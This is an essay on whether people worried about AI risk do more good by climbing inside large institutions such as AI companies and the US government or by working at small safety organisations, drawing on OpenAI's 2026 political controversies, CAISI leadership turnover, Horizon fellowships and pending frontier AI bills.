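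On 1 June OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, would be open about it if that changed, and let no outside political group speak for it. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that a senior executive previewed the statement to staff that day. Employees had also complained about an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Around the time of the statement, OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one.

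Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future had announced another $25 million from the couple. A rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, attributed his decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. That may be right, but the second donation was due in the first quarter, so it was already late by the May meeting.

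The statement also did not mention that, according to Transformer, Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future and the head of an affiliated group had named OpenAI as one of his funders a month earlier. Leading the Future denied ever receiving money from OpenAI.

Staff could not have matched the super PAC's spending. A group of them said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, which had raised about $742,000 by the end of June. Leading the Future had raised nearly $76 million, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026). The employees had influence because the company needed them and many of them objected together, which a lone official in a ministry can't do. But their win concerned OpenAI's politics, not how fast it builds more powerful models.

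Daniel Kokotajlo's career supports parts of both arguments. After leaving OpenAI for the AI Futures Project, he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a report that 80,000 Hours calls influential. His time at OpenAI presumably taught him things and made people more willing to listen to him, but he needed to leave to run an organisation devoted to the risk. He did what Ngo had recommended, but we can't tell from one success how many people start the same way and never leave.

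### Sympathetic people in ordinary agencies

A commenter on the EA Forum had considered a similar plan while working on wild animal welfare: placing sympathetic people in US agencies such as the Fish and Wildlife Service, where they could nudge decisions to help animals when nobody else cared. The commenter did some interviews, looked at historical cases, and decided against it because the recruits would probably absorb the agency's values before their chance came, and because even fairly senior officials often have little control over the final decision.

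The commenter thought AI companies carried the same risk and guessed that, at best, one in ten safety researchers who joined would stick to the plan. The other nine would have given the company their talent and made their friends less willing to oppose it. Someone replied that well over 10% of the effective altruists who took finance jobs to donate seemed to have kept their values. Neither had data, and the person replying admitted that finance may be an easier test, because a bank's aims are mostly unrelated to the movement's, while an AI company's plans may directly conflict with them.

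This is a serious problem for the argument from unrewarded choices, which works only if officials have both the freedom to act and the will to use it. The retail employee who helped push through a switch to cage-free eggs apparently had both. But the commenter did not describe the historical cases, so it is hard to judge whether that employee was a rare exception.

### Evidence that would settle the question

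A good study would record people's aims before they start their jobs, then follow them for at least ten years in government, companies and small organisations. Researchers would have to track down those who stopped responding. They would also need to ask separately what people value, what they do about it and why either has changed, so that a new parent with no spare time isn't counted as someone who has given up their aims.

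Even then, people who choose a ministry may differ from those who choose a nonprofit. Researchers could help with this by comparing people who narrowly got into an AI safety fellowship with people who narrowly missed out. The two groups are probably much alike, since MATS found that its applications predict later performance poorly. If the rejected applicants more often joined government or large companies, and those who joined lost interest in AI risk at a much higher rate, the employer would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to allow for the chance that rejection itself put people off.

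Measuring influence would instead require records of what an institution planned to do before its staff objected. For example, if Brockman had already decided by April not to make the second donation, the employees had less influence than it appeared.

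## Whether influence comes in time and lasts

### How long the climb takes

Not everyone who joins a large institution will rise in it. In *How valuable is ladder-climbing outside of EA*, Linch (2021) asked EA Forum readers whether someone with average prospects of promotion should take a job at an EA organisation or start climbing the ladder somewhere like Google, the CIA or the US Congress. The person in question would be a decent but not outstanding hire at the EA organisation and isn't entrepreneurial.

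Linch leaned towards the EA job. Linch thought that people who do an extraordinary amount of good in ordinary institutions are unusually good at rising through the ranks, unusually quick to spot a chance and act on it, or both. An economist at the US Food and Drug Administration spotted such a chance when they had to evaluate a ban on trans fats. They realised that it mattered far more than anything else in the job and devoted all their effort to it. Jason Matheny, who rose to run the intelligence research agency IARPA, had both talents. Linch knew of no real example of someone who had succeeded just by rising through the ranks.

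People of average ability can help in smaller ways, by telling the movement what is going on in their field or helping others get hired. One commenter suggested that 200 people in fairly senior posts at the world's top organisations would be useful just for making introductions, and guessed that perhaps 10% to 20% of people who prefer EA jobs should work their way up in large institutions instead. But an introduction is much less valuable than control of a budget, which is the main reason to join a large institution.

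80,000 Hours advises against starting at the bottom of the civil service because it takes a long time to rise, though it thinks the civil service can suit people who are already fairly senior or have a lot of career capital from elsewhere.

The wait matters more if powerful AI is close. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved one of his forecasts from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast is for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, goes much further. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed.

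Forecasts that move this much in a year are a poor basis for choosing an exact date. Governments will also have decisions to make after such AI arrives, perhaps more than before. Even so, a graduate who expects to reach a senior post in 2040 is betting that decisions made before then won't already have determined the outcome.

### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on the deadline. Suppose a person at a small organisation does 1 unit of good a year. In a large institution, the same person does nothing useful for four years, then has a 20% chance of getting a post worth 20 units a year. Each year they also have a 5% chance of losing their aims, which would make the post worth nothing.

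The expected value of the institutional route in any year after the fourth is 0.2 × 20 × 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of years since the start. That is about 3.1 units in year five, falling to 2.4 in year ten. The institutional route totals about 3.1 units over five years, compared with 5 at the small organisation, and about 16.4 over ten years, compared with 10. The totals are equal after about six years.

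This comparison favours the small organisation because it assumes that nobody there drifts. It also uses a much lower rate of drift than the roughly 15% a year that Savoie's counts imply. The table shows the effect of changing these two assumptions.

| Yearly drift | Small organisation, 5 years | Large institution, 5 years | Small organisation, 10 years | Large institution, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
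| 5%, large institution only | 5 | 3.1 | 10 | 16.4 |
| 5%, both | 4.3 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 16.4 |
| 15%, large institution only | 5 | 1.8 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 15%, both | 3.2 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

The small organisation does better over five years in every row. Over ten years, it does better only if drift is both fast and confined to the large institution. Fast drift alone therefore doesn't defeat the case for large institutions, because people may drift just as fast elsewhere.

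The 20% chance is also a guess, and the ten-year result would reverse if the chance were below about 12%, which it might well be for Linch's average climber.

### Quicker ways in

Supporters of government work can reply that few people need to spend four years doing nothing useful. For people who expect the key decisions to come soon, 80,000 Hours suggests fellowships, which place people in government quickly, and congressional staff jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree and can lead to faster promotion.

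The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the best-known fellowship for this purpose, placing technology experts in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), people who applied by August 2026 would train part time from January 2027 and start work that summer, about a year after applying. Junior fellows, however, can only go to think tanks.

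Horizon has also added a senior level for people with at least 12 years' experience, who may lead projects and advise top officials. A separate programme places people who already know government in executive branch offices as soon as possible. The four-year wait in the example is therefore too pessimistic for a mid-career expert. If the wait were one year and the chance of getting the post stayed at 20%, the post would need to be worth only about 7.5 units a year to match the small organisation over five years, compared with about 32 if the wait were four years.

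Horizon says over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles, but that figure doesn't show how many would have done so anyway. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* provides a better test. It uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to four other American fellowships and compares fellows with finalists who had similar backgrounds and motivation. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship, and were still more likely to work in government eight years after starting it. So fellowships probably get people into government and keep them there, but the study did not address whether those people then change any policy.

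The quick routes to influence also tie people to a party. Congressional staff almost always have to choose one, and switching later is rare. The president's political appointees usually have more influence than civil servants, but they nearly always need ties to the president's party and leave when it loses power. 80,000 Hours warns that even a past donation can rule someone out of these jobs. Civil servants can stay through a change of president, but they take longer to reach influential positions.

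### Three directors in eighteen months

People can lose senior posts quickly. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's centre for testing AI models, left in February 2025 after a year. By then, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), the centre had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. This was a substantial achievement for one year, and she did not have to wait a decade for the chance.

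In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, by then called CAISI, but he was gone within days. The department told The Daily Signal that it had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* instead cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was already feuding with the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that no business working with the US military could also work with Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.

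If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of the same experience that qualified him for it. That is a problem for anyone who plans to build career capital at a frontier AI company and then move into government, at least while the company and the government are at odds.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, didn't last either. Fall had the political background that Burns lacked, having run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, but he resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks.

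It had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News carried the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money. Its annual budget was $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

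The losses extended beyond that one small office. The new administration also quickly pushed out most of a group of AI experts hired under President Biden, according to Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (2025). They had worked on projects such as tax filing and Social Security waiting times, so fear of AI doom was hardly the reason. Trump's own advisers also had short tenures. David Sacks left his White House post for an advisory council early in 2026, and Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

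The worked example assumes that a person who reaches a powerful post and keeps their aims will also keep the post. That assumption looks much too optimistic for Washington, though a short stay can still be worthwhile, as Kelly's was.

### When the movement's name becomes a liability

In September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Sacks said groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

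The attacks don't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But for someone seeking a job in this administration, the opinion of the people hiring matters more. When an official raises AI risk, colleagues may treat it as a sign of belonging to the wrong side, even if the official has never been involved in the movement.

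Suspicion of the movement's influence in Washington predates this administration. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through Horizon. More than a dozen worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led on AI for the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

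Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Other critics thought the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, or help big companies by making it harder for small ones to compete.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. However, in a 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular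 worldview.

The dispute returned in 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One had worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

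Horizon's defence is plausible, but it makes the fellowship weaker evidence for the career argument. If fellows hold a wide range of views and do whatever their host office wants, their presence in important offices doesn't mean those offices are doing more about AI risk. If some fellows push their own priorities, the critics are partly right. A fellow's most defensible role is to give a senator accurate advice about AI and let the senator decide, which may still be valuable in an office where nobody else understands the subject.

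### People who lasted, and people who worked from outside

Tom Kalil shows what a long stay can achieve. He joined the White House in 1993 and spent 16 years there under Presidents Clinton and Obama, working on the early internet, nanotechnology and brain research. He had little formal power. When he wanted a line in a presidential speech, he found the speechwriter and asked them to add it. When colleagues were slow to finish something, he set a date for a meeting with the president. But even Kalil's service had an eight-year gap, while George W. Bush was president.

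Britain's AI Security Institute, where Jade Leung works, and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before the companies released them. Getting that access was an achievement, but the companies gave it voluntarily. It is hard to tell how much effect the tests had, or to separate Leung's contribution from her colleagues'.

International bodies can take much longer. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to write the text and left open whether it would be binding.

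Some people have influenced governments from outside. In 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, wrote a proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He later testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony he had heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, told colleagues that its analyses had informed new export controls. Both men had worked in the Biden White House, which presumably helped them get heard. Their careers support the plan of learning inside government before leaving, though RAND is a large contractor, not a small safety organisation.

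A student can't estimate their chance of success from these stories. We hear about Kalil because he did well. Three success stories like his would read the same whether 30 people had tried, a 10% success rate, or 3,000 had, a 0.1% rate. Burns is a selected case too, because newspapers rarely cover an official who keeps a job and quietly does it well. To estimate a rate, someone would have to start with everyone who entered, as the People Lab did with its applicants, and then find out what each person changed.

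### A window in December 2026?

Political interest in AI safety has come and gone before. The British government held an AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By early 2025 the series had become the AI Action Summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone recommends using quiet periods to draft rules that are politically impossible at the time, so they are ready when interest returns.

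Interest had returned by September 2026. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. But on the same day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators said none of the AI bills was moving. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

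According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on licensing, by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

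That is not yet a policy window in Congress, because members can introduce bills that have no chance of passing. These bills will also lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again. 80,000 Hours points out that bills rarely pass alone and usually have to be attached to one that must pass, such as the annual defence bill. Senators did this with Banks's chip bill in 2025. Repeating this requires knowing which committee staff to approach and when, and people who have worked in Congress are much more likely to know that.

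The White House moved faster. Its new task force on AI, the SI Force, told frontier AI companies to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing. So the administration that had called fears of AI a hoax in September was putting some controls on it by December. Officials whom the president's team trusted were best placed to shape those controls, and that probably ruled out most people with visible ties to effective altruism.

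In September, small organisations such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI and Encode AI joined larger groups such as Consumer Reports in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026). They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and the preservation of strong state laws. The December bills contain much of this. The letter may have helped, or the signatories and the bills' sponsors may both have been responding to that summer's alarming AI incidents.

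If one of the bills passes, the Commerce Department will need people who can write the rules and run the tests. Its existing testing centre has had no permanent director since July. A civil servant with years of experience in the department would be useful then, and so would an outside expert who could start within weeks, if the White House let them stay.
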